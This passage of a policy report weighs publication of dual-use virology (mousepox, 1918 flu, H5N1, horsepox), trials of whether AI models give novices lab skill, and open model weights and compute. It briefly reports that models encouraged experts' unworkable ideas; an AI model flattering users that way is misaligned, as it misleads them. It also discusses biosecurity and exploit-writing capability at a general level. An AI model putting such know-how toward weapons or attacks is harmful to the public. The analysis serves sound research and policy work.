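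The Australian government thought publication was safer because it feared that another laboratory might make the same kind of change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Opponents said information about manipulating smallpox could only endanger society. A second group, at the same institution as the authors, argued that scientists could have predicted the result and so should never have done the experiment. If the result was predictable, a skilled attacker would have learned less from the paper than its critics feared, though other readers may still have learned a good deal.

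Some experts also credited the paper with showing that a vaccine alone might not be enough, which encouraged work on drugs against smallpox. The United States approved the first such drug in 2018. The paper was not the only reason, because the anthrax letters of 2001 had made the American government willing to spend heavily on biodefence regardless. Nobody is publicly known to have misused the result.

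### The 1918 influenza virus, 2005

The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed at least 50 million people. In October 2005 American scientists published the last part of the virus's genome in *Nature* and an account of the reconstructed live virus in *Science*. They wanted to learn why it had been so deadly, so that health officials could recognise a similar strain. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a new panel that advised the US government, considered the papers beforehand and supported publication.

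The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy attacked the decision in the *New York Times*. They thought the genome was worse than the design of an atomic bomb, because someone using it would not need plutonium or enriched uranium. This uses the bottleneck argument as a case against publication. They said much less about the skill needed to turn a sequence into a virus.

Researchers later tested modern drugs and vaccines against the reconstructed virus in animals, and some gave protection. Many people now also have partial immunity from catching related strains, so the virus would probably do less harm today than in 1918. As with mousepox, there is no known case of misuse.

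### Bird flu, 2011 and 2012

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. Lewis and colleagues cite World Health Organization (WHO) figures of 454 deaths among 860 confirmed cases since 2003, although mild cases may have gone uncounted. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made forms of the virus that could spread between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans.

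In December 2011 the advisory board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Influenza researchers agreed to pause such experiments the following month. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers, the board voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both appeared in full that year.

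Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the reversal to important details that came out when influenza specialists met at the WHO. She takes this as a reason to include people who do such experiments in any review. Philip Egert, another of the roundtable's reviewers, notes that one of the studies took ten years to prepare and four to carry out. An eight-page article could not convey everything the team had learned, so it is doubtful that terrorists could have repeated the work from it. A government with its own influenza laboratory would have been in a much better position.

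Supporters of publication argued that health officials needed to know which changes in wild viruses to look for. Officials have since used the published findings defensively, checking bird flu samples against them. Critics reply that a change may act differently in another strain, so the findings give only a rough warning. They also object that the scientists created a danger instead of studying an existing one. That objection would apply even if the papers had stayed secret, because a virus can escape from a laboratory without an attacker. No misuse of these papers is known either.

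### Horsepox, 2018

In January 2018 David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta reported in *PLOS ONE* that they had made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is not a serious threat to people, but it is related to smallpox, which the world eradicated in the 1970s. The drug company Tonix paid for the work because it hoped to turn the virus into a safer smallpox vaccine. Evans also wanted to settle whether scientists could re-create an extinct poxvirus, because some governments were planning as if it were impossible.

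Biosecurity experts, including Gregory Koblentz and Tom Inglesby, objected that the paper made it easier to bring back smallpox. They thought the case for the vaccine was weak because other vaccines were already available or well advanced in development. A committee at the journal reviewed the paper for possible misuse and decided that its benefits outweighed the risks. Tonix has since tested the virus in animals as a vaccine against smallpox and mpox, a related human disease. Nobody is known to have used the paper to make a dangerous virus.

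The horsepox experiment challenges the argument that tacit knowledge limits who can make biological weapons. According to a WHO report, Evans's work had not required exceptional skill, money or time. But Evans had worked on poxviruses for decades and, like the weapons veterans Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed, may have found easy what others would find hard. The experiment shows what an expert team could do in the 2010s, but not whether a less expert team could have succeeded.

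### Why a quiet record is weak evidence

In these four cases, critics warned of catastrophe and the journals published. No disaster is publicly known to have followed, but that does not prove the critics were wrong.

How reassuring this is depends on how likely the critics thought a catastrophe was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mousepox paper had created a one-in-five chance of a catastrophe each year. The chance of avoiding one in the 25 years since would be less than half a per cent, so the record would nearly rule out a risk that high. If the paper had instead added a risk of one in 1,000 each year, the chance of 25 years without a catastrophe would be about 97.5 per cent, almost the same as if the paper had been harmless.

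A risk that small can still matter. If the catastrophe would kill as many people as the 1918 pandemic, a yearly risk of one in 1,000 means an average of 50,000 deaths a year. The defensive benefits might be greater, but we cannot determine this from the absence of an attack so far.

The record of misuse is also incomplete. As with Morland's hydrogen bomb article, a government that benefited would keep quiet, and a group that tried and failed might never be discovered. Some readers may be unable to use a paper now but able to later, as tools improve. The lack of known misuse counts against the claim, made by few serious critics, that publishing such a paper quickly leads to an attack.

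The uncertainty weakens the case for restrictions just as much. The absence of an attack is not evidence that secrecy would have prevented one, and estimates of a rare risk can be large or small depending on the probability assumed. Lewis and colleagues' case for caution is strongest for contagious viruses. Applying the same caution to every finding about infection would stop a great deal of useful medicine.

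### Rules in 2025 and 2026

In all four disputes, people argued about publication only after the scientists had the result. By then it was hard to keep secret, and arguing in public risked drawing attention to dangerous information. Lewis and colleagues therefore want scientists to look for possible misuse before they begin the research.

Governments had mostly left publication to scientists and journals. Since 1985, official American policy has been to keep fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. In 2003 a group of journal editors agreed that they could turn down a paper if its likely harm outweighed its benefits. The Dutch government was stricter about Fouchier's bird flu paper and made him apply for an export licence before he sent it abroad. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence.

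American policy has since focused on which experiments the government funds. In late 2014 the government paused funding for some *gain-of-function* research, which gives a pathogen new abilities such as spreading more easily. It lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced a special review. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research and to write stricter rules. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that the order led to the suspension of 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

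The stricter rules, dated 20 July 2026, replace a 2024 policy that relied mainly on lists of pathogens, according to Mondaq's legal briefing *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International*. The new policy can apply to any biological agent if the work might produce one of several dangerous outcomes and cause serious harm to society. The government will not fund work that clearly meets this description, and an independent body will review borderline projects. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Agencies have 120 days, until mid-November 2026, to issue detailed guidance.

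In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a longtime critic of dangerous gain-of-function experiments, welcomes the new US policy. He reads it as ruling out work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's and any reconstruction of the 1918 virus. The policy also bars funding for mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Purely computational research can continue unless it leads to a prohibited agent or involves a country or institution that the government distrusts.

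Other scientists are less pleased. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation think the vague wording could make the rules more confusing. One of them is Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long called for stricter controls. According to 虎嗅网, he thinks the policy could turn out too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a Johns Hopkins immunologist and one of Lewis's co-authors, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

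Their disagreement with Wain-Hobson reflects how hard such rules are to write. A list of pathogens is clear, but it would miss a dangerous experiment on an unlisted one, as the mousepox work showed. A rule about possible outcomes covers more, but scientists have to predict their results to know whether it applies, and the mousepox researchers said theirs had surprised them.

The policy works mainly by controlling what the American government pays for. It can't withdraw papers already in print, and the government would need new legislation from Congress to manage the risks of privately funded research. The policy would probably not have stopped either of the poxvirus papers, since Australian scientists did the mousepox work in Australia and a private company paid for the horsepox work in Canada.

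## Trials of whether written or AI guidance replaces laboratory skill

The weapons programmes in the last section differed in their documents, materials, staff and management, so comparing them cannot show how much the documents alone contributed. An experiment can measure the effect of guidance if everyone gets the same laboratory and supplies and only some people get better guidance. AI chatbots have made such experiments practical. A chatbot can find published knowledge, explain it and apply it to a user's particular problem, but it can't supply an organism, a laboratory or practical skill. If beginners fail because they lack these, a chatbot should help them very little.

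### Tests on paper

Early studies asked people to plan an attack, without any laboratory work. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, reported one such exercise at the RAND Corporation and found that the models of the time did not substantially increase the risk. Walsh (2024) thought the exercise had too many limitations to be conclusive and valued it mainly as a guide to designing better studies. Those models are now long out of date, and planning is only the first part of the work.

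The Virology Capabilities Test comes closer to measuring laboratory skill. SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, built it from difficult questions about troubleshooting experiments, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, syndicated from The Economist, reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the portions they took, while the latest models, working alone, scored between 55 and 61 per cent, about as well as teams of top virologists. The article counts 322 questions and an AI developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts 279, but the report gives a similar expert score (21.1 per cent) on the questions without images. Even o3, an OpenAI model from early 2025, beat 94 per cent of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that measures what AI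 systems can do.

Beginners who took the test with a model's help averaged only 28 per cent, which was better than the experts but far below what the models scored alone. Some of the gap may come from comparing different generations of models, but beginners can also ask the wrong question or reject a correct answer. Even so, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that beginners with models outperformed beginners with only the internet on written and computer-based tasks, and sometimes outperformed experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports an average gain of 4.16 times across eight sets of tasks.

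### The 2025 laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this help carries over to physical work. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had at most ten participants. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' practice in the relevant techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that companies normally use to catch dangerous requests.

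Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They had safety training but no instructions, and they had to choose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks modelled how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

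Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is very weak evidence either way. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 40.4 per cent would succeed with AI and 18.8 per cent without it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

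Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The data make a much larger effect unlikely, at least for these models and users. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

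Other results also suggest that AI helped modestly. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent learned to keep cells growing, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and they did it about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and some of its members might have gone on to succeed with more than eight weeks.

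The trial could not test whether AI helps people get the inputs, because Hong and colleagues supplied them. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which describes another test of hazardous knowledge, argues that some knowledge helps attackers get around shortages of equipment and supplies. The trial did not test this kind of substitution, discussed earlier in the report, because participants faced no shortages. The researchers also split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them, so even participants who succeeded did not show that they could set up a laboratory and run a whole project.

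The internet-only group may be more relevant to the question of open publication. Five people in it, with almost no experience, completed the core tasks using only what anyone can find online. More than half the group learned to keep human cells growing, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, above any single AI model. Video apparently conveys some of the skill that written instructions leave out, so published knowledge now includes a little of what used to be tacit. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's authors, warns in *Bio hazards* (2026), a fuller version of The Economist's article, against dismissing the fact that any beginners succeeded.

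### Why the written test and the bench disagree

Models that outscored virologists on written tests gave beginners little measurable help in the laboratory. One reason is that experts write the test questions in technical language and have already picked out the relevant facts. A beginner has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and judge the answer. In the trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Heavy users of the models did no better at growing cells than light users. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less confident that it was helping them, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped.

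Everyday laboratory work is also messier than the tests given to models. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) criticises existing tests for using charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may miss the ambiguity of failed experiments. Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tried to get closer to real work in *BenchBench-Protocol*, which tested models on 149 changes that scientists had made to published methods. The best of nine models, Claude Opus 5, scored 59.2 per cent, and the others scored between 34.1 and 47.1. This weakness matters because adapting a published method to a new setting also took the Stepnogorsk factory three years.

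Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice explains many of the beginners' failures. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they re-examined the records of the DNA task, in which participants first had to choose the right materials, a step they could do entirely at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group chose correctly but only 12 of them went on to succeed, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

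The participants' notebooks showed that many had ordered the right materials along with wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used a combination and a method that could have worked. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore as high as 41 per cent, whereas the original analysis implied 21 per cent. These 29 may have been more skilled than the rest, in which case 41 per cent is too high for beginners in general. But choosing the wrong materials is a failure of explicit knowledge, which a better model can correct without teaching anyone laboratory technique.

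Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and are better at answering badly written questions. If so, a paper that beginners can't use today may become usable once a better model explains it. No known misuse has followed the mousepox and bird flu papers, but for most of the time since their publication, readers had no such help.

### Whether tacit knowledge is overrated

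Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that people can develop biological weapons without tacit knowledge. They think safety assessments should never have assumed otherwise, and that this assumption creates a false sense of security. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and past efforts to write down the steps for producing contagious viruses.

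The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can sometimes learn difficult practical work from documents. But it is one success, and records seldom include people who try such things and give up. It also involved an explosive, whereas Ouagrham-Gormley's point was about living organisms, which react to small changes in their surroundings. The written steps for viruses are more relevant. Stepnogorsk's staff also had complete instructions and still struggled, but they were trying to make a weapon in bulk. An attacker with a contagious virus would not need to, so both sides could be right about the cases they have in mind.

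Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, take a more moderate position than Brent and McKelvey. They and their SecureBio colleagues estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, a whole procedure in weeks to months, and how to diagnose an unfamiliar failure in years. They think the simplest kind of misuse needs only the basic skills.

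The 2025 trial fits their estimate for individual techniques, since so many beginners taught themselves to grow cells. It fits less well with the idea that basic skills are enough, because only about 6 per cent of all participants completed the three core tasks, even with everything supplied and nobody hunting for them. Jia and colleagues also cite the 131,500 biology degrees that American institutions awarded in 2022 as evidence that ordinary people can learn laboratory work. Most of those graduates had teachers, so the figure is little evidence about people learning alone, though it does show how many people are no longer beginners.

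Ouagrham-Gormley's main reply is that someone who needs a model's advice cannot tell when the advice is wrong. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she adds that tacit knowledge includes more than the tips experts can put into words. Experts do some things unconsciously, some knowledge belongs to a team and mostly disappears when the team breaks up, and some lies in the way an organisation works.

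The trial supports her point about bad advice. Joe Torres, one of its senior authors, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Such errors will give less protection as models make fewer of them, and Torres notes that newer models already seem less prone to them. Her point about teams should hold for longer, though it applies more to a large programme than to a few people repeating a published technique.

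Machines may also take over some of the manual work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, one of OpenAI's models wrote and ran a procedure that assembled DNA on a laboratory robot. The robot replaces manual skill, but it is itself an industrial input that an attacker would have to buy or get access to. Governments can monitor equipment sales more easily than they can monitor people acquiring skill.

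### People who already have some training

If bad advice is the problem, people who can recognise it should gain more from AI than beginners do. According to *Bio hazards*, many researchers, including Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, worry particularly about people with some expertise. The biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange likewise argues that moderately skilled people matter more than novices. Such people can use knowledge they could not have worked out for themselves. The trial deliberately excluded them, so its result is only weak reassurance about them.

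Most of the evidence on trained users comes from the AI companies. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons. This is a cautious standard, and it does not show that the models would provide such help. *Bio hazards* reports that Anthropic then tested its Mythos and Opus models on people with doctorates. Those using the models worked much faster and wrote better plans for complex virology experiments than people using only the internet. Yet every plan contained critical errors that would have made the experiment fail. The models also tended to encourage experts who proposed unworkable ideas.

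In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. These are a company's conclusions about its own product, and outsiders can't easily check them. They fit the bottleneck view, since better guidance is worth most to people who already have the laboratory, money and staff, but that isn't very reassuring because those people could also do the most damage.

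It is hard to run trials as quickly as new models are released. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and four more capable models came out in the six months it took to publish the results. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, describes a small planning trial with 2026 models that found no statistically significant benefit. Its main weakness, like that of RAND's exercise, is that it involved no laboratory work. Laboratory trials with 2026 models are under way, and Active Site, the non-profit that ran the 2025 trial, scheduled a follow-up for later in 2026, but none appears to have published results.

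### What forecasters expect

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent on the assumption that AI had matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which most of the experts did not expect until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched such a team by April 2025.

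Taken literally, this means the experts should now put the risk five times higher. But o3 was one of the models available to the beginners in the laboratory trial, and it did not measurably help them complete the core tasks. The experts had probably assumed that a model with a high test score would also give its users practical abilities, which o3 did not do.

A second survey asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial itself. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the median predictions with those results.

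| Completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted by 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Predicted by 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Predicted by all 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest off. The groups were small, but the result fits Ouagrham-Gormley's finding that weapons scientists forget how much they know.

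Parry and colleagues then told the forecasters the results and asked them again about the risk of a major outbreak. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The original estimates had varied widely, with a quarter of the forecasters at or below 0.005 per cent and another quarter at or above 1 per cent.

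The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without. Their median estimate of the risk slightly more than doubled, to 0.7 per cent. If the risk were simply the chances of each step multiplied together, a fivefold rise in the success rate would have raised it fivefold. They may have thought that much of the risk comes from accidents and from people who are already skilled, or doubted that success in a trial would carry over to a real attack. They didn't expect such a result soon, as their median prediction for the AI group's success rate was 7 per cent in a 2026 repeat and 11 per cent in 2030.

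GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a model based on historical cases and expert opinion to estimate the risk from lone attackers. If AI enabled an extra ten in every hundred people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. No result in the 2025 trial comes close to that assumed increase, but the trial did not test graduates with later AI models.

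In the institute's first survey, the experts estimated that if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the yearly risk of a major epidemic would be 1.25 per cent without new safeguards. Their estimate fell to 0.4 per cent, close to the original level, if AI companies kept the trained parameters of the most capable models to themselves and stopped users from getting around the models' restrictions, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Screening controls an input, so the experts evidently thought that physical controls could still reduce the risk a lot when skill was no longer much of a barrier.

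## AI research, model weights and the need for computing power

Keeping a model's trained parameters private, one of the safeguards in that survey, withholds a finished product as well as knowledge. A trained AI model is a computer file, so it can be sent over the internet, unlike a bomb or a vial of virus.

AI's main industrial input is computing power, or *compute*. People usually measure it in operations, the single arithmetic steps a chip performs. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and report that GPT-4 cost up to $100 million in 2023. They add that money alone isn't enough, because training on this scale is a difficult engineering problem.

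A developer can publish ideas, code, data or a model's trained parameters, known as *weights*. Publishing code and data saves readers a lot of work, but they still need just as much computing power to train the model. If the developer publishes the weights, readers need only enough computing power to run it.

Running a model can be very cheap. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that a long simulated hacking attempt, at advertised prices, cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. The largest open models still need specialised hardware, but others run on a personal device (Hedlin 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Models small enough for consumer graphics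 chips match the performance of the best models within a year, according to *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

Small models are so good partly because developers spend more on training them. Epoch AI found in 2025 that recent models were trained on about 20 times more data per parameter than a well-known 2022 study recommended. The extra training produces a smaller model that is cheaper to run, which benefits anyone who downloads the weights.

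Computing power is a much weaker barrier for some specialised models. Pilz and colleagues note that training AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ operations, roughly a thousandth as many as GPT-3. They warn that similar tools could help someone develop biological weapons. Withholding the weights of such a model would do little to stop others from obtaining one like it if the paper explained how to train it, since many universities could afford the computation.

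### How published methods shrink the input

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. When they publish a method, everyone who can use it needs less computing power, much as improvements in ordinary industry brought centrifuges within reach of more countries.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok-3. If efficiency improves threefold each year, a developer could get the same result two years later with about 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations (4.6 × 10²⁶ divided by 9). If it improves sixfold each year, about 1.3 × 10²⁵ would be enough, which is less than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

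| Improvement each year | Operations needed after two years | Time until a hundredth of the original is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 5.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 years |

The table covers the range of two to six times a year that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) takes from a 2024 study. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a central figure of about three times. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used a different method and got estimates that were somewhat higher but broadly consistent with earlier work.

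Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined four estimates of how fast the computation needed for a given level of AI performance falls. He arrived at a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. His main source found a factor of about 3.2 a year for running a model, and the other three concern training. He says existing estimates differ by a factor of ten, and that this is the largest source of uncertainty in his forecast of whether AI progress could speed itself up.

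Part of the disagreement is less serious than it sounds. One influential estimate is that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. A critic thinks the true figure may be about a tenth of that, but over 11 years this lowers the yearly improvement only from about 2.5 times to 2.0 times.

Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times more computation each year. Together with a threefold gain in efficiency, this would cut the cost of a given level of performance nearly fourfold every year. Costs fell at a similar rate in an older example. According to Pilz and colleagues, training a program to recognise images at a certain accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

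Gains in training efficiency make rules based on the size of a training run less effective over time. If efficiency tripled each year, a rule covering every run above 10²⁶ operations would apply to Grok-3 but not to an equally capable model trained two years later. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and would therefore have to monitor more and more developers.

Some developers have reduced the computing power they need much faster than these averages. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about a ninetieth of that, yet had almost the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Even a sixfold yearly improvement would have cut the requirement by a factor of less than three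 in that period.

Epoch AI calls its Grok 4 figure speculative, and xAI may have used more computation than it needed. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored higher a month later with about an eighth as many operations. Another possible explanation is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. This doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights, so selling access to a model can also pass on some of the capabilities it gained in training.

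### Whether the leaders gain more

Pilz and colleagues argue that greater efficiency has two effects. More people can afford to train a model of a given quality (the *access effect*), and people who could already afford to do so can train a better one (the *performance effect*).

They imagine a large company, a smaller one and an individual, who all want "Capability X". Suppose, with invented numbers, that these three can afford 100, 10 and 1 units of computing power. Training a model with Capability X takes 200 units at first, and efficiency triples each year. The large company can train one after one year, when it takes about 67 units, the smaller company after three years, and the individual after five. By then, the large company can do with its 100 units what would have taken 24,300 at the start, so it is still far ahead.

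If the large company had published its weights in the first year, the individual would have had Capability X four years sooner. A paper describing the method might also have helped, but the individual would still have had to wait until training became affordable.

Leading developers have also been increasing their budgets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the computing power used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so these developers have been gaining from both larger budgets and better methods.

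Groups with more computing power may also get more out of the same methods. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without various innovations. Most innovations improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and by about the same amount at every model size they tested. But the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, helped more as models grew. It was 7.9 times as efficient as the older design it replaced at one level of performance, and 29 times as efficient at a higher level.

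Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data account for 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the gains they could explain. They conclude that published progress has benefited developers with a lot of computing power more than small ones. But their largest test model had only about 29 million parameters, so their figures for leading models are extrapolations. Their conclusion also concerns training from scratch, which someone who downloads a model doesn't need to do.

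How much the leaders' advantage matters for safety depends on the threat. If defenders can use better models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them, it helps that the strongest models belong to a few companies that others can supervise. But an attacker with a sufficiently dangerous biological capability wouldn't need the best model. Pilz and colleagues accept that biology may favour attackers so heavily that defenders couldn't make up for it with a better model. In that case, how many people have access matters more than how far ahead the leaders are.

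### How far open models trail closed ones

Downloading weights is a much quicker way to get an advanced model than waiting for training to get cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on its index. In May 2026 it estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January, or eight points on the index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

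AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse in the simulated attacks. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months, so open models seemed to be catching up.

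That trend may not have lasted. In October 2026, GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Epoch AI and AISI use different methods, so this doesn't prove that the gap widened again, but it is a reason not to extrapolate AISI's trend. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, says that standard tests are incomplete because they leave out the software tools that models normally work with.

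A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In April 2026, two of those closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. The Decoder reports that Moonshot's later Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but was still far behind the leading American models.

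AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. When one company withholds the weights of a dangerous model, the delay may last only until another company releases an equally capable one. Four to seven months is long enough to repair a lot of software, but much too short to develop a vaccine and make enough for the world unless scientists have already done most of the work.

### Attacks that need only computers

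Access to weights matters most when a computer can do the whole attack. A hacker still needs a target and some way in, but doesn't have to make anything physical. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

AISI's results for complete attacks are less alarming. Breaking into its simulated company network requires 32 steps, which is about 20 hours of work for a human expert. On average, GLM-5.2 kept pace with a leading closed model up to step 11 and then got stuck. A well-protected company would also have defenders trying to stop the attack, which the simulation did not.

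In biology, a person has to carry out the model's advice in a laboratory. The 2025 laboratory trial found that models gave beginners no clear benefit on the core tasks. Those models ran without safety classifiers, so the result is a rough guide to how little an open model of the same ability would have helped the same beginners.

This contrast is less alarming for catastrophic risk than it first appears. Weights replace most of the missing inputs for hacking, but a hacker would have to disable something physical that many people depend on, such as electricity or water, to kill as many people as a pandemic. A contagious disease could kill that many directly, but a downloaded model can't make one on its own.

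### How much risk open release adds

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor and Bommasani (2024) argue that the danger of an open model should be judged by its *marginal risk*, the extra risk from deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or existing technology such as internet search. This is the same idea as uplift, applied to society as a whole.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises six steps for estimating how much risk the open release of a model adds. An analyst specifies the threat, then estimates how large the risk would be without open models, and then how good the defences would be without them. The last three steps are to give evidence of the risk the release adds, consider how hard it would be to defend against, and state the remaining uncertainty. For a claim that a model helps people make viruses, the second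 step would mean finding out how many people could make them using the internet alone, as the 2025 trial did for beginners.

Kapoor and Bommasani found that most earlier studies had not clearly measured marginal risk. That is a fair criticism of any study that shows a model giving dangerous information without checking whether a search engine gives it too. But a lack of good studies doesn't show that the risk is low. Kapoor and Bommasani also thought the marginal risk was low for tools that find software flaws automatically, though they expected it to change as models and defences improved. The hacking results of 2026 have made that judgement harder to defend.

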